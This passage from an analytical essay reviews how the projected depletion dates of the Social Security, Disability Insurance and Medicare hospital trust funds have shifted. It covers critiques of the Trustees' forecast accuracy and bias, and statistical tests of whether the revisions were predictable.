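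The forecast depends on what caused the Disability Insurance fund's gains, since those from a strong job market should reverse in a recession, while those from changes in the nature of work may last. The 2020 recession should have helped separate the two causes, but the Social Security Administration closed its field offices for two years, and disability applications fell even as people lost their jobs.

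### Why the date jumped so far

The Disability Insurance fund's projected depletion date moved 33 years between the 2018 and 2020 reports, though disability itself had changed far less. In 2017, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Social Security Trustees*, the Trustees added five years to the projection after the number of beneficiaries unexpectedly fell from 8.9 million to 8.8 million.

Such jumps happen because, under the rule in the previous section, a small gain can move the date by decades once the yearly shortfall is close to zero. The Social Security Board of Trustees' *2020 OASDI Trustees Report* (2020) says DI's cost and income had become so close that the date was "very sensitive to small changes".

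Reserves alone are a poor guide to the depletion date of a fund like Disability Insurance (DI). DI began both 2014 and 2020 with reserves equal to 62 percent of a year's cost, but the Trustees expected it to run out in under three years in the first case and in 45 years in the second. The 2020 report's intermediate assumptions put depletion in 2065. Under its high-cost assumptions, the fund would have run out in the fourth quarter of 2026, and under its low-cost assumptions, reserves kept growing throughout the ten-year projection. Given that range, 2065 deserved little weight as a specific year.

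DI's projected depletion dates therefore include two kinds of warning that look alike in a list. The warnings that the fund would run out in 2016 were correct, and Congress prevented depletion with a law enacted about a year ahead. The warnings of depletion between 2022 and 2032 needed no further action, because the projected shortfall disappeared. In 2016 the Trustees wrote that the need for legislation "remains most pressing" for disability insurance, but DI recovered without another rescue.

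In hindsight, DI needed help for only a few years, at a time when forecasters thought it had a lasting problem. Subtracting the whole transfer under the 2015 law from the $223.0 billion that DI held at the end of 2025 still leaves roughly $100 billion, or somewhat less if the interest earned on the transfer is also subtracted. The temporary transfer fit the need better than a permanent one would have, though nobody could have known that in 2015.

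### Medicare's hospital fund, 1992 to 2026

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Its Hospital Insurance fund (HI) pays for hospital stays and related care. Like Social Security, the fund gets most of its income from a payroll tax, which is 2.9 percent of earnings with no upper limit. The law does not specify what would happen if the fund ran out.

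HI has faced projected depletion for nearly as long as it has existed. In 1970 the Trustees expected it to run out in two years. In 1992 they projected depletion in 2002, or in 2009 under optimistic assumptions, and called the fund "severely out of financial balance". The table gives the date in every report since then, with the causes of the changes from 1998 onward, as listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare* (2026).

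| Reports | Projected year of depletion | Main causes of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1997 | 2002, 1999, 2001, 2002, 2001, 2001 | Fast-rising costs; 1993 tax law |
| 1998–2002 | 2008, 2015, 2025, 2029, 2030 | 1997 budget law; strong economy; action against fraud |
| 2003–2009 | 2026, 2019, 2020, 2018, 2019, 2019, 2017 | Slower wage growth; higher hospital costs; 2003 Medicare law; recession |
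| 2010 | 2029 | Affordable Care Act |
| 2011–2012 | 2024, 2024 | High unemployment and slow wages |
| 2013–2015 | 2026, 2030, 2030 | Lower spending than expected |
| 2016–2021 | 2028, 2029, 2026, 2026, 2026, 2026 | Lower wages than expected; 2017 tax law |
| 2022–2024 | 2028, 2031, 2036 | Strong jobs and wages; lower spending |
| 2025–2026 | 2033, 2033 | Higher use of hospital care |

The first large change in the projected depletion date followed the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, which reduced payments to private Medicare plans and set payment rates in advance for some providers. Within three reports, the date moved from 2001 to 2025. The Congressional Research Service credits the law, efforts against fraud and the economic boom for the 24-year change, but does not separate their effects.

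The fund's accounts suggest that slower spending growth mattered more than the boom did. Payroll tax revenue rose by 37 percent from 1990 to 1995 and only a little faster, by 47 percent, from 1995 to 2000. Laws that raised and then removed the ceiling on taxable earnings had boosted the earlier figure. Spending rose by 76 percent in the first five years and by 11 percent in the next five. Congress wrote the law to slow spending, but the slowdown was large enough that slower growth in health costs generally may have contributed.

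The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is the clearest example of legislation moving the date. It slowed the growth of payments to hospitals, cut payments to private plans and added a 0.9 percent tax on high earnings. The projected depletion year for Medicare's hospital fund moved from 2017 to 2029 in one report. In 2011, a weak job market brought it forward to 2024.

Those gains depend on Congress leaving the payment cuts alone. Every year since 2010, Medicare's actuaries have published an alternative projection in which some of the cuts are phased out. In the latest version, the phase-out starts in 2028 and has little effect before 2030, so the depletion year is still 2033. The added cost comes in later decades, much as it does when the Social Security Trustees assume a lower birth rate.

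Slower cost growth then helped on its own. HI's spending rose only 12 percent from 2010 to 2015, and the date moved from 2024 to 2030. The Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees wrote in 2016 that they could not tell how much of the national slowdown in health costs came from the weak economy and how much from lasting changes in medical practice. That year they moved the date two years earlier, to 2028, although the 75-year outlook had barely changed. The projections had worsened in the near years, and the trustees had already expected only small balances in 2028 and 2029.

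Four straight reports, from 2018 to 2021, then projected that Medicare's hospital fund would run out in 2026. That year is almost over, and the fund still has money. It ran a surplus of $18.2 billion in 2025 and ended that year with $255.7 billion, and the Trustees expect another surplus, of $6.2 billion, for 2026. The projected date moved ten years later between the 2021 and 2024 reports, and the Congressional Research Service names no new law among the reasons. Employment and wages grew faster than expected after the pandemic, people used less care, and Medicare changed how it counts medical education when it sets payments to private plans. If the current projection is right, the 2021 projection was at least seven years too early, though it looked only five years ahead.

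Since 1997, yearly revisions have moved the hospital fund's projected depletion date later by a total of 60 years and earlier by 28, for a net gain of 32. Of the 60 years, 12 came in the report that first counted the Affordable Care Act. Another 24 came in the three reports after the 1997 law, when legislation and the economic boom both contributed. The remaining 24 came mostly from a better economy and lower spending. Legislation therefore accounted for somewhere between a fifth and three-fifths of the 60 years. The warnings were partly useful and partly wrong, but the exact proportions can't be determined.

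Under current projections, the hospital fund's depletion date is only slightly more sensitive to cost errors than Social Security's. If the hospital fund's costs ran 3 percent above projection every year, it would run out in late 2031, about a year and a half early. The same error in Social Security's costs would bring the combined Social Security funds' date forward by about a year and a quarter. Both figures leave out interest. The larger swings in the hospital fund's date more likely come from larger errors in forecasting medical spending and from Congress's frequent changes to payment rates than from greater fragility.

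### How fast a date recedes

A simple measure makes it easier to compare these records:

rate of retreat = years the projected date moved ÷ years between the two reports

At a rate of 0, the projected depletion date doesn't change, so depletion gets a year closer every year. At a rate of 1, the date moves a year later every year, so depletion never gets closer. At a negative rate, the date moves earlier.

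| Fund | Reports compared | Projected year | Rate of retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare hospital fund | 1992 to 2026 | 2002 → 2033 | 0.91 |
| Medicare hospital fund | 1997 to 2026 | 2001 → 2033 | 1.10 |
| Medicare hospital fund | 2002 to 2026 | 2030 → 2033 | 0.13 |
| Combined Social Security | 1997 to 2026 | 2029 → 2034 | 0.17 |
| Combined Social Security | 1994 to 2008 | 2029 → 2041 | 0.86 |
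| Combined Social Security | 2012 to 2026 | 2033 → 2034 | 0.07 |
| Disability Insurance | 1995 to 2015 | 2016 → 2016 | 0 |
| Disability Insurance | 2015 to 2020 | 2016 → 2065 | 9.8 |

Between 1992 and 2026, the hospital fund's projected depletion date moved 31 years later, nearly as fast as time passed, so the time left before depletion fell only from ten years to seven. The combined Social Security date moved just five years later in the 29 years after 1997, and the time left fell by three-quarters, from 32 years to eight.

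The rate at which a depletion date recedes can vary greatly with the period chosen. The hospital fund's date has receded almost as slowly as Social Security's since 2002, when the hospital fund's outlook was at its most optimistic. From 1994 to 2008, the combined Social Security date receded nearly as fast as the hospital fund's has since 1992. The rate also depends on the forecaster. In June 2015 the Congressional Budget Office expected the combined funds to run out in 2029, and by early 2026 it expected 2033, so its date receded by a little under 0.4 years per year. The Trustees' date was 2034 at both times.

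The measure also doesn't show why a date moved. DI's rate of 9.8 after 2015 combines the effect of a law, which moved the date by about six years, with a forecasting error of more than 40 years. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous. DI's projected date was the same in 1995 and 2015 because the effects of a boom and a recession offset each other, and the fund then came within about a year of depletion, almost exactly when the Trustees had projected.

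The rate is low for the combined Social Security funds partly because Congress has not rescued them. The laws Congress has passed since 1997 have, on balance, increased the program's 75-year deficit by about 0.4 points. If Congress had raised taxes or cut benefits in that time, the depletion date would have moved later, as the hospital fund's did after 1997 and 2010.

The earlier rescues were also politically easier than anything now available to OASI. In 2015 Congress covered DI's shortfall from a fund more than 80 times its size, without raising taxes. Much of the relief for the hospital fund came from paying hospitals and insurers less, which did not directly cut anyone's benefits. OASI lost $200 billion in 2025, and at that rate DI's entire reserve would cover little more than a year of losses.

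## How accurate the projections have been

Few projected depletion dates are ever reached, so researchers have tested the Trustees' yearly projections behind those dates, comparing projected cost, income and reserves with the actual amounts.

### Errors at different distances

In 2023 the Congressional Research Service measured the errors in the intermediate projections from the reports since 1983, grouping them by the number of years ahead. The table gives the average size of the error, in either direction, as a percentage of the projected figure. The last column gives the average error in the trust fund ratio in percentage points.

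| Years ahead | Income rate | Cost rate | Trust fund ratio | Trust fund ratio, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 3 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 4.3% | 7.9% | 14 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 13.5% | 27 |
| 6 | 1.2% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 35 |
| 8 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 19.8% | 49 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 7.2% | 22.4% | 64 |
| 15 | 2.1% | 4.9% | 39.6% | 106 |

The income rate is easy to project because Congress sets the tax rate. The cost rate is harder to project, and the reserves are much harder. The average error in the trust fund ratio was 2.5 percent one year ahead and about 40 percent fifteen years ahead, while the average error in the cost rate rose from 1.4 percent to 4.9 percent.

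That last cost-rate figure probably makes the projections look more accurate than they were. The average error rises to 8.2 percent eleven years ahead, falls to 4.2 percent at seventeen years and passes 10 percent at 23, and there is no good reason for forecast errors to follow that pattern. Many older reports gave long-range figures only for every fifth year, so the fifteen-year average is based on 14 projections, compared with 33 at eight years. The eight-year comparison, 7.5 percent against 19.8 percent, is more reliable.

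Later changes in the law caused some of these misses. Until 1986, for example, the law allowed no cost-of-living increase in a year when prices rose by less than 3 percent. Congress removed that limit, which allowed 21 increases that the old law would have blocked.

### How a small error in cost becomes a large error in reserves

Cost and income are annual amounts, while the reserves are the running total of all past income minus all past cost. If cost is higher than projected for seven years in a row, the reserves fall short of their projected level by the sum of all seven errors.

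The Congressional Research Service gives average cost-rate errors of 0.17, 0.33, 0.52, 0.67, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.90 percent of payroll for projections one to seven years ahead. These add up to 4.2 percent of one year's payroll. The program cost about 12.5 percent of payroll in a typical year of that period, so these errors would throw off the reserves by about a third of a year's cost, or 34 points on the trust fund ratio. The actual average error in the ratio at eight years was 49 points. The rest could come from errors in projected income, interest on the shortfall, and errors in the yearly cost used to calculate the ratio.

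The sum works only if the errors run in the same direction from year to year. If the Trustees projected too high one year and too low the next, the errors would cancel and the reserves would be much easier to project. The size of the actual misses suggests that the errors mostly did not cancel.

The yearly shortfall is also a small difference between two large numbers, the program's cost and its income. It is projected to be about a sixth of cost in 2034, so if cost turned out 3 percent higher and income stayed the same, the shortfall would grow by about 18 percent.

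### Errors in one direction after 2000

These averages leave out the direction of the errors, so they don't show whether the Trustees lean toward optimism. Kashin, King and Soneji tested this in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015). They collected the financial projections in the reports from 1978 to 2013 and the life expectancy projections from 1982 onward. They then subtracted the outcome from each intermediate projection and checked whether the outcome fell between the low-cost and high-cost projections.

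Until about 2000 the errors scattered on both sides of zero. After that, most of them made the program look healthier than it turned out to be. Kashin, King and Soneji, in *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts*, a companion paper, put numbers on the change:

| Projection of the cost rate | Reports through 1999 | Reports from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
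| One year ahead | 0.05 points too high | 0.52 points too low |
| Five years ahead | 0.10 points too high | 1.38 points too low |

The life expectancy projections were the least accurate. The 2005 report projected a period life expectancy of 16.6 more years for men aged 65 in 2010, but the actual figure was 17.9. (Period life expectancy assumes that one year's death rates last for the rest of a person's life.) The reports from 1982 to 2010 gave 29 ranges for this figure, and only one included 17.9.

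A forecaster is well calibrated if ranges offered as 95 percent likely contain the outcome about 95 percent of the time. Only one of the 29 ranges contained the outcome, which is far below any such standard, but the Trustees attach no probability to their low-cost and high-cost figures. All 29 ranges were also for the same number, so a single unexpected run of falling death rates among older men could make nearly all of them miss. The result is therefore much weaker evidence of poor calibration than 28 independent failures would be.

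Birth projections were also inaccurate. The 2010 report overestimated that same year's fertility rate by 0.15 children per woman, or about 315,000 births. Projections of legal immigration, whose level Congress largely sets, were much more accurate.

Kashin and colleagues calculated that the recession that began in December 2007 could explain only part of the errors in the 2010 life expectancy figures. Death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises, and earlier studies suggest that each percentage point of unemployment lowers them by about half a percent. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies a drop of 2.3 percent, but the errors were equivalent to death rates 5.2 percent lower for men and 7.6 percent lower for women. The errors had also begun several years before the recession. Kashin and colleagues have a weaker case on the finances, and in the companion paper they grant that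 bad luck may be a reasonable explanation for the cost rate considered alone.

### The critics' explanation and remedies

To project death rates, the actuaries start from the recent trend for each age group, sex and cause of death. Over about 25 years they move each trend in a straight line toward a long-run rate of decline, which they choose by judgment. With five age groups, two sexes, seven causes and three sets of assumptions, they had to choose 210 long-run rates. (In 2012 they cut the causes to five and the total to 150.)

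Kashin and colleagues argue that nobody can keep so many connected choices consistent, and they found some odd results in the projections. In one, death rates from heart disease among men aged 50 to 54 eventually fell below those of men aged 45 to 49. In another, a rising death rate from diabetes among older men turned downward for no stated reason.

In anonymous interviews with many people involved in the forecasts, most said that the chief actuary's office valued consistency from year to year over accuracy in any one year. Several thought that Stephen Goss, the chief actuary, kept a private list of assumptions that needed changing and made each change when it would offset another. Goss himself had spoken publicly of balancing new ideas against "the desire for consistency and stability over time".

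The Social Security Advisory Board, a bipartisan government body, appoints a Technical Panel of outside experts every four years. The panels of 1999, 2003, 2007 and 2011 all recommended assuming a faster long-run decline in death rates than the Trustees did, but the Trustees kept their assumed rate of decline below all four recommendations.

Kashin and colleagues think politics explains why the trouble with the projections began around 2000. President George W. Bush campaigned to move part of Social Security into personal accounts, and both parties fought over how bad the outlook was. The researchers believe the actuaries "hunkered down" to keep politics out of the forecast and also kept out real information about how long people were living. They assume the actuaries had good intentions. In their view, more effort would not have helped, because people making many discretionary choices under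 pressure cannot see their own biases.

They therefore want the Trustees to publish a review of past errors every year, and the actuaries to release enough data and code for outsiders to reproduce the projections. They would replace most of the hand-picked rates with a formal statistical model that assumes neighboring ages and years have similar death rates. Where judgment is still needed, they think the people choosing an assumption should not see its effect on solvency until they have finished.

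It is plausible that the actuaries held changes back, but this is hard to confirm from anonymous interviews. If they did, successive revisions should tend to go in the same direction. Whether they do is a separate statistical question.

### The actuaries' reply

The dispute had started in January 2013, when King and Soneji argued in a *New York Times* op-ed that the actuaries had left out the effects of smoking and obesity and that the program was in worse shape than people thought. Goss, Wade and colleagues replied for the Office of the Chief Actuary in *The Nature and Evolution of Social Security Projection Methodologies* (2013). According to passages quoted by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, they wrote that the historical death rates already reflected smoking and obesity, so King and Soneji had counted both twice. They added that King and Soneji's results, like the Technical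 Panel's, lay "within the range of reasonable uncertainty" (reprinted by the blog Actuarial Eye, 2013).

The office replied to the 2015 papers with two notes. In the first, on life expectancy, the Social Security Administration's actuaries conceded that recent reports had underestimated it and blamed changes in the trend that nobody could see in time. Death rates at ages 65 and over have fallen in bursts:

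| Period | Average yearly fall in death rates, ages 65 and over |
|---|---|
| 1954–1968 | 0.02% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.86% |
| 1982–1999 | 0.25% |
| 1999–2010 | 1.62% |

The actuaries' near-term projections of death rates largely extend the recent trend, and the latest data are about four years old when a report comes out, so the projections are wrong whenever the trend changes. In the 1980s, the actuaries projected that death rates would keep falling fast, and they overestimated women's life expectancy. In 2007, they projected that a slow decline would continue, and they underestimated it. By 2014 the projections had caught up with the trend, and new Medicare figures for 2011 and 2012 were very close to them.

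The note also disputes the critics' use of the Human Mortality Database, a research collection that combines state death records with census population counts. The actuaries use Medicare enrollment records, which cover almost everyone over 65 and include proof of age. Between 1982 and 2010, life expectancy at 65 rose by 0.4 years more in the database than in the Medicare records, which could explain up to about a third of the 1.3-year error in the 2005 report. Kashin and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the agency's own data and found no important differences, so the choice of data affects the size of the error more than whether there is one.

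*A Brief Comparison of Basic Financial Projections Since 2000* (Goss, Wade and colleagues, 2015) compares projections of economic growth made in 2001 and 2008 by the Trustees, the Congressional Budget Office and the White House. All three failed to predict the recession both times, which produces errors in one direction for years. The Trustees' 2001 projection was the closest of the three.

Neither note addresses the charge that the office holds back changes to keep its forecasts consistent, or explains why outcomes fell outside the published ranges so often. Meyerson's analysis for Congress, *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security* (2015), points out that the office publishes documentation of its methods and that an independent accounting firm has audited the projections since 2006. The Technical Panel (2007) had set a higher standard for transparency, that outsiders should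 be able to "nearly replicate" the estimates.

### How much of the error came from longevity

Charles Blahous, one of the two public trustees at the time, called the critics' facts essentially correct but disagreed about what they meant. In *The Social Security Trustees’ Respectable Projection Record (Part 1)*, he argued that the program's finances were worse than projected mainly because the recession cut revenue. Spending in dollars stayed close to the projections throughout.

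This is compatible with the finding that the Trustees underestimated the cost rate by 1.38 points. If taxable payroll is lower than projected, the cost rate will be higher than projected even when the program spends exactly what the actuaries expected. A large part of the cost-rate error after 2000 therefore came from errors in projecting wages and employment.

Longevity accounted for only a small part of the forecasting error. The critics estimated that the 1.3-year miss in the 2005 report meant about 151,000 more men drew benefits in 2010 than expected. If each received $15,000, they would have cost around $2.3 billion, in a year when the program cost $712.5 billion. The effect on the depletion date was also modest. Meyerson reports that King and Soneji's life expectancy projections would have moved the date two years earlier, and the 2011 Technical Panel's would have moved it one year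 earlier.

Blahous also concluded that the Trustees' projections would have been no more accurate if they had followed all the advice of the period's three panels. The panels had recommended assuming faster wage growth as well as longer lives. Assuming faster wage growth would have improved the projected finances just before a decade of weak wages.

Blahous partly accepted the charge of consistency bias. He wrote in *The Social Security Trustees’ Projection Process* that an assumption is much more likely to appear in a report if it appeared in the previous one. When the trustees could not agree on a change, they sometimes kept the old figure for another year. He had seen political appointees defer to career staff, which also favors keeping things as they are.

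*Critiques of the Social Security Trustees Report* (Warshawsky 2015) was more critical. Mark Warshawsky, who had worked on the reports as a Treasury official, compared each year's spending from 1984 to 2013 with the projection published a year earlier. He found that the Trustees had tended to underestimate spending since 2000. The errors were small for the retirement fund (OASI), at most 3.4 percent, and larger for the disability fund (DI), up to 5.7 percent. He saw no evidence of political pressure to alter assumptions, but he suggested that the chief actuary might be deliberately playing down the program's financial problems to head off benefit cuts.

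Warshawsky's main example was disability. The 2011 panel had urged the Trustees to assume more new disability awards, and they largely ignored the advice. Warshawsky found the evidence for the panel's view compelling. Awards then fell well below even the Trustees' assumption, so following the advice would have made the error larger. This removes the best evidence for his theory about motives, though it doesn't disprove the theory.

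The next panel was less critical of the actuaries. Its chair, Munnell, reported in *Social Security Technical Panel Concludes Trustees Assumption Reasonable* (2015) that the Trustees' methods and assumptions were reasonable, though the panel's own changes would have raised projected costs by 0.7 percent of payroll. The 2019 panel still wanted more transparency and more modern methods, according to *Panel offers a tune up for SSA trustees' report* (2020), a newsletter from the research center MRDRC.

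### What happened after 2010

The critics' data on life expectancy stopped in 2010, after a decade of rapid gains. The gains slowed between 2009 and 2019, and death rates then rose in the pandemic, according to slides in the Conference of Consulting Actuaries' *Demographics Assumptions Setting Post-COVID* (2023). In 2015 Social Security's actuaries had correctly suggested that another turning point might already have happened. Anyone who had extended the pace of 1999 to 2010 would have made the same kind of mistake that the actuaries made in 1982 and 2007, this time by overestimating life expectancy.

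In the Social Security Administration's slide presentation *The Future of Mortality, Disability, and Work* (2023), the actuaries expect further reductions in mortality to be harder to achieve, because the remaining causes of death include cancer, violence and dementia, and because obesity has spread. According to a press report reposted by the blog Social Security News, Goss told a conference that the mortality forecasts behind the 1983 reform were "remarkably accurate". He blamed the earlier depletion date on rising inequality, since earnings above the taxable maximum are not subject to the payroll tax. The forecasts were accurate only over the whole period, because they overshot for years and then undershot for years, and the errors offset each other.

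The critics who thought the Trustees' long-run assumption about births was too high turned out to be right, and the Trustees have since lowered it several times. This is the clearest case of repeated errors in the same direction, though it has hardly changed the projected depletion date.

King told reporters in 2015 that Social Security would be insolvent "before everyone thinks". At the time, the Trustees projected depletion in 2033, and they now project 2034. The few checks available since then don't show consistent optimism either. OASI entered 2018 with slightly more in reserve than the 2012 report had projected. In 2024 the combined reserves fell by less than expected, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in 2025 income exceeded the projection. The Service also reports that Warshawsky later compared three- and five-year projections by the Trustees and the Congressional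 Budget Office over 2011 to 2021 and found that neither was clearly better.

### Whether a proposal's effect can be smaller than the error

The actuaries also estimate, or "score," how proposed laws would affect the program's finances. Kashin and colleagues examined 110 scores made since 2000. In 42 percent of them, the predicted effect was smaller than the average forecasting error over the same period. In the companion paper, they applied a stricter test to 75-year scores made since 1993 and found that fewer than one in ten could be distinguished from forecasting error.

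The economist Peter Diamond objected that this compares the wrong things. If the actuaries misjudge future wages, they make the same mistake in the forecast with the new law and in the forecast without it, and most of the mistake drops out when they subtract one from the other. Kashin, King and Soneji (2016), in *Scoring Social Security Proposals*, replied with a formula. Call the forecast under current law B and the forecast under the proposal C. Then

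variance of (C − B) = [1 + a(a − 2r)] × variance of B

where a is the spread of C's errors divided by the spread of B's, and r is the correlation between the two. Diamond's case is the one where a and r are both close to 1, so the right side is close to zero. But if a is more than twice r, the estimated effect of the law is less certain than the forecast itself. Kashin and colleagues put a at 3.5 and r at 0.51.

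Those two numbers seem to come from comparing many different proposals. Scores for a set that includes both tax increases and private accounts will vary widely even if every score is perfect, so the spread is a poor guide to the uncertainty of any one score. Diamond has the stronger argument for simple changes, since a one-point increase in the payroll tax rate brings in about 1 percent of payroll regardless of births or wages. Kashin and colleagues make a reasonable argument about laws that would change when people retire or how much they save, because nobody has observed the program under such a law. Either way, the 42 percent figure doesn't show that 42 percent of the scores were useless.

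### A date six to eight years away

OASI's reserves are projected to run out in about six years, and the combined funds' in about eight. The Congressional Research Service argued in 2023 that the projected date becomes more reliable as it gets closer. Its figures support that, but the percentage errors in its table can't be applied directly to current projections. The average error of 19.8 percent at eight years comes from a period when the reserves were often worth more than two years of cost. The combined reserves at the start of 2034 are projected to equal 7 percent of a year's cost, so the percentage error will probably be larger.

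A better method is to apply the average past error to the projected cost rate and recalculate the depletion date. For the 2026 report, the average error for projections made the same number of years ahead is 0.17 percent of payroll in 2027, rising to 0.90 percent in 2033. If cost exceeded the projection by these amounts, the combined funds would hold about $450 billion less than the projected $559 billion at the end of 2032 and would run out around March 2033. If cost ran below the projection by the same amounts, and the yearly shortfall otherwise kept growing by about $35 billion a year, they would last until the second half of 2036. Both estimates leave out interest. A typical past error would therefore move the combined date a little over a year earlier or about two years later. OASI is projected to run out sooner, and a rougher version of the same calculation moves its date less than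 a year earlier, to early 2032.

The same method can be used to check the Trustees' simulations, which put depletion between 2032 and 2039 in 95 percent of runs. If errors follow a bell curve, a 95 percent range should extend about two and a half times the average error in either direction. An unfavorable error of that size would exhaust the combined funds in early 2032. A favorable one would nearly close the shortfall in 2034, and the reserves would last well past 2039. By this crude test, the early end of the published range looks about right, and the late end may be too early.

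Earlier ranges for the depletion date have been passably accurate. Blahous notes that the 2003 report gave an 80 percent chance of depletion between 2034 and 2057. If the combined funds run out in 2034, that will be the first year of the range. The forecast was made more than 30 years ahead and did not account for the worst recession in decades. 2034 is well inside the 2014 report's range, which Meyerson gives as 2030 to 2040.

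The evidence is thinner than the number of projections suggests. The 33 comparisons at eight years come from about 40 years of history, which is only five separate eight-year periods. The same recession fell within eight years of every report from 2000 to 2007, so those projections failed together, and one such event gives little basis for estimating how often another will come. The reserves also grew for most of the period. The program has been drawing them down only since 2021, and forecasters have had little practice projecting a fund close to zero since the early 1980s.

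## Whether the revisions were predictable

Several people Kashin and colleagues interviewed thought that the chief actuary held changes back until they would offset one another. Comparing projections with outcomes can't settle whether he did, because a projection can miss for many reasons and most of the outcomes are still years away. The changes from one report to the next are better evidence. If the actuaries incorporated new information gradually, one year's change would help predict the next.

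### A test that needs no outcomes

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. The paper's test uses fixed-event forecasts, which are forecasts of the same event made at different times. The projections of Social Security's 2034 cost in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports are an example. A revision is the change from one such forecast to the next.

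An actuary who publishes a cost of 18.0 percent of payroll for 2034 but already expects to raise it to 18.2 percent next year should have published 18.2, because that was the actuary's best estimate. An efficient forecaster revises only in response to news, and nobody can predict this year's news from last year's. Nordhaus and Durlauf write in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* that a rational forecaster's adjustments should fluctuate randomly.

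The test is a regression:

this year's revision = a + b × last year's revision + error

If the forecast is efficient, b is zero. A positive b means revisions tend to continue in the same direction, which economists call forecast smoothing. A negative b means they tend to reverse, as they would if the forecaster overreacted to news and then corrected the mistake.

To see what a coefficient of 0.8 implies, imagine a forecaster who each year publishes a blend of 80 percent of last year's figure and 20 percent of the current best estimate. The revisions then have a b of 0.8. If new data justify raising the projected cost by 1 point and no other news arrives, the published figure catches up slowly:

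| Report after the news | Revision | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | +0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3rd | +0.13 | 0.49 |
| 4th | +0.10 | 0.59 |
| 5th | +0.08 | 0.67 |
| 10th | +0.03 | 0.89 |

After three reports, the forecast is still missing half of the news. Anyone who saw the first revision of 0.20 could have predicted further revisions totaling 0.80. With a b of 0.3, the forecaster would incorporate 70 percent of the news in the first report and 97 percent within three.

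The test uses only the forecasts, so a researcher can apply it today to a projection for 2095. But it can't show whether a forecast is good. A forecaster who is wrong by the same amount every year passes, and so does one who ignores public information in a way that leaves no pattern in past revisions. Nordhaus called this standard "weak" efficiency.

Smoothing is common but not universal. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. But *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018), which looked at whether revisions predict forecast errors, reports that forecasters typically overreact.

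### Four decades of reports

Lahiri, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Inefficiency in Social Security Trust Funds Forecasts*, applied Nordhaus's test to the intermediate projections in the Trustees reports from 1980 to 2020. They used the cost rate, the yearly balance of income minus cost, and the trust fund ratio. For each target year they calculated the revision between consecutive reports and regressed it on the revision a year earlier. These are the values of b for projections up to ten years ahead:

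| Reports | Cost rate | Yearly balance | Trust fund ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1990–1999 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2000–2009 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The 1980s figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and all the later ones are significant at the 0.1 percent level. The first two columns are nearly the same test, because the income rate barely changes and nearly all the movement in the yearly balance comes from cost.

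The reports of the 1990s and 2000s appear to have incorporated only a fifth to a third of new information about cost in the first year. This fits the charge that the office valued consistency. Kashin and colleagues thought the actuaries had become defensive around 2000, during the fight over personal accounts, but that explanation fits less well because by this measure the smoothing was already strong in the 1990s.

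The near-zero estimate of b for the 1980s may be partly due to the 1983 law, which changed the projections a great deal in a single report. A regression gives large revisions the most weight, so one very large change not followed by a similar one pulls b toward zero, regardless of how the actuaries handled ordinary news.

### Why projections beyond 40 years blur the result

Adding more distant projections makes the later reports look more efficient. The table gives b for the cost rate as the sample takes in targets further ahead:

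| Reports | Up to 10 years | Up to 20 years | Up to 40 years | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 1990–1999 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2000–2009 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.09 |

(The 1990s row never changes because it rests on the same 82 observations throughout, so it contains no evidence about longer projections.)

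Lahiri and colleagues question the improvement on the right. They plotted the revisions for targets up to 2095 and found that those made from 2010 to 2019 for distant years were small and random. They argue that forecasters looking that far ahead don't know how much to revise, since later news may offset today's, so they make only minor adjustments to their earlier beliefs. Such revisions produce a b of zero or below even if no forecaster uses new information well. Nearly half of the full sample for 2010 to 2019, 351 of 751 observations, has a target more than 40 years away, so the full-sample estimate understates the smoothing in the rest. Lahiri and colleagues therefore advise against using projections beyond 40 years, which they write "do not seem to have any redeeming value".

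The advice about the test is sound, but the conclusion about the projections is stronger than the evidence supports. A recession in 2009 may have almost no bearing on 2080, in which case actuaries are right to leave the 2080 figure alone. The regression result would look the same if they had neglected to update it.

The distant projections have also been revised more since the study's data ended. In the *2024 OASDI Trustees Report* (2024), the Social Security Trustees raised the projected cost rate for 2098 from 17.77 to 18.12 percent of payroll. The next year they raised the rate for 2099 from 18.16 to 18.34 percent, and in 2026 they put the rate for 2100 at 20.02 percent, about 1.7 points above the previous year's figure for 2099. They also lowered expected births in all three reports, first cutting the long-run assumption from 2.0 to 1.9 children per woman, then delaying the year the country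 reaches 1.9 by ten years, and then cutting the assumption to 1.75. Three revisions in the same direction are consistent with smoothing, though three is a small number.

### How much weight the coefficients can bear

The samples are smaller than they appear. The 0.81 figure comes from 95 observations, but those come from only about ten reports. When the actuaries lower their wage forecast, the projections for all the next ten years change together, so ten revisions may reflect a single piece of news. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling different target years to make the test more powerful when forecasts are few, and Lahiri and colleagues do the same. Their results held when they allowed for errors shared within a target year or within a distance, but they don't mention errors shared within a report, where common news would matter most.

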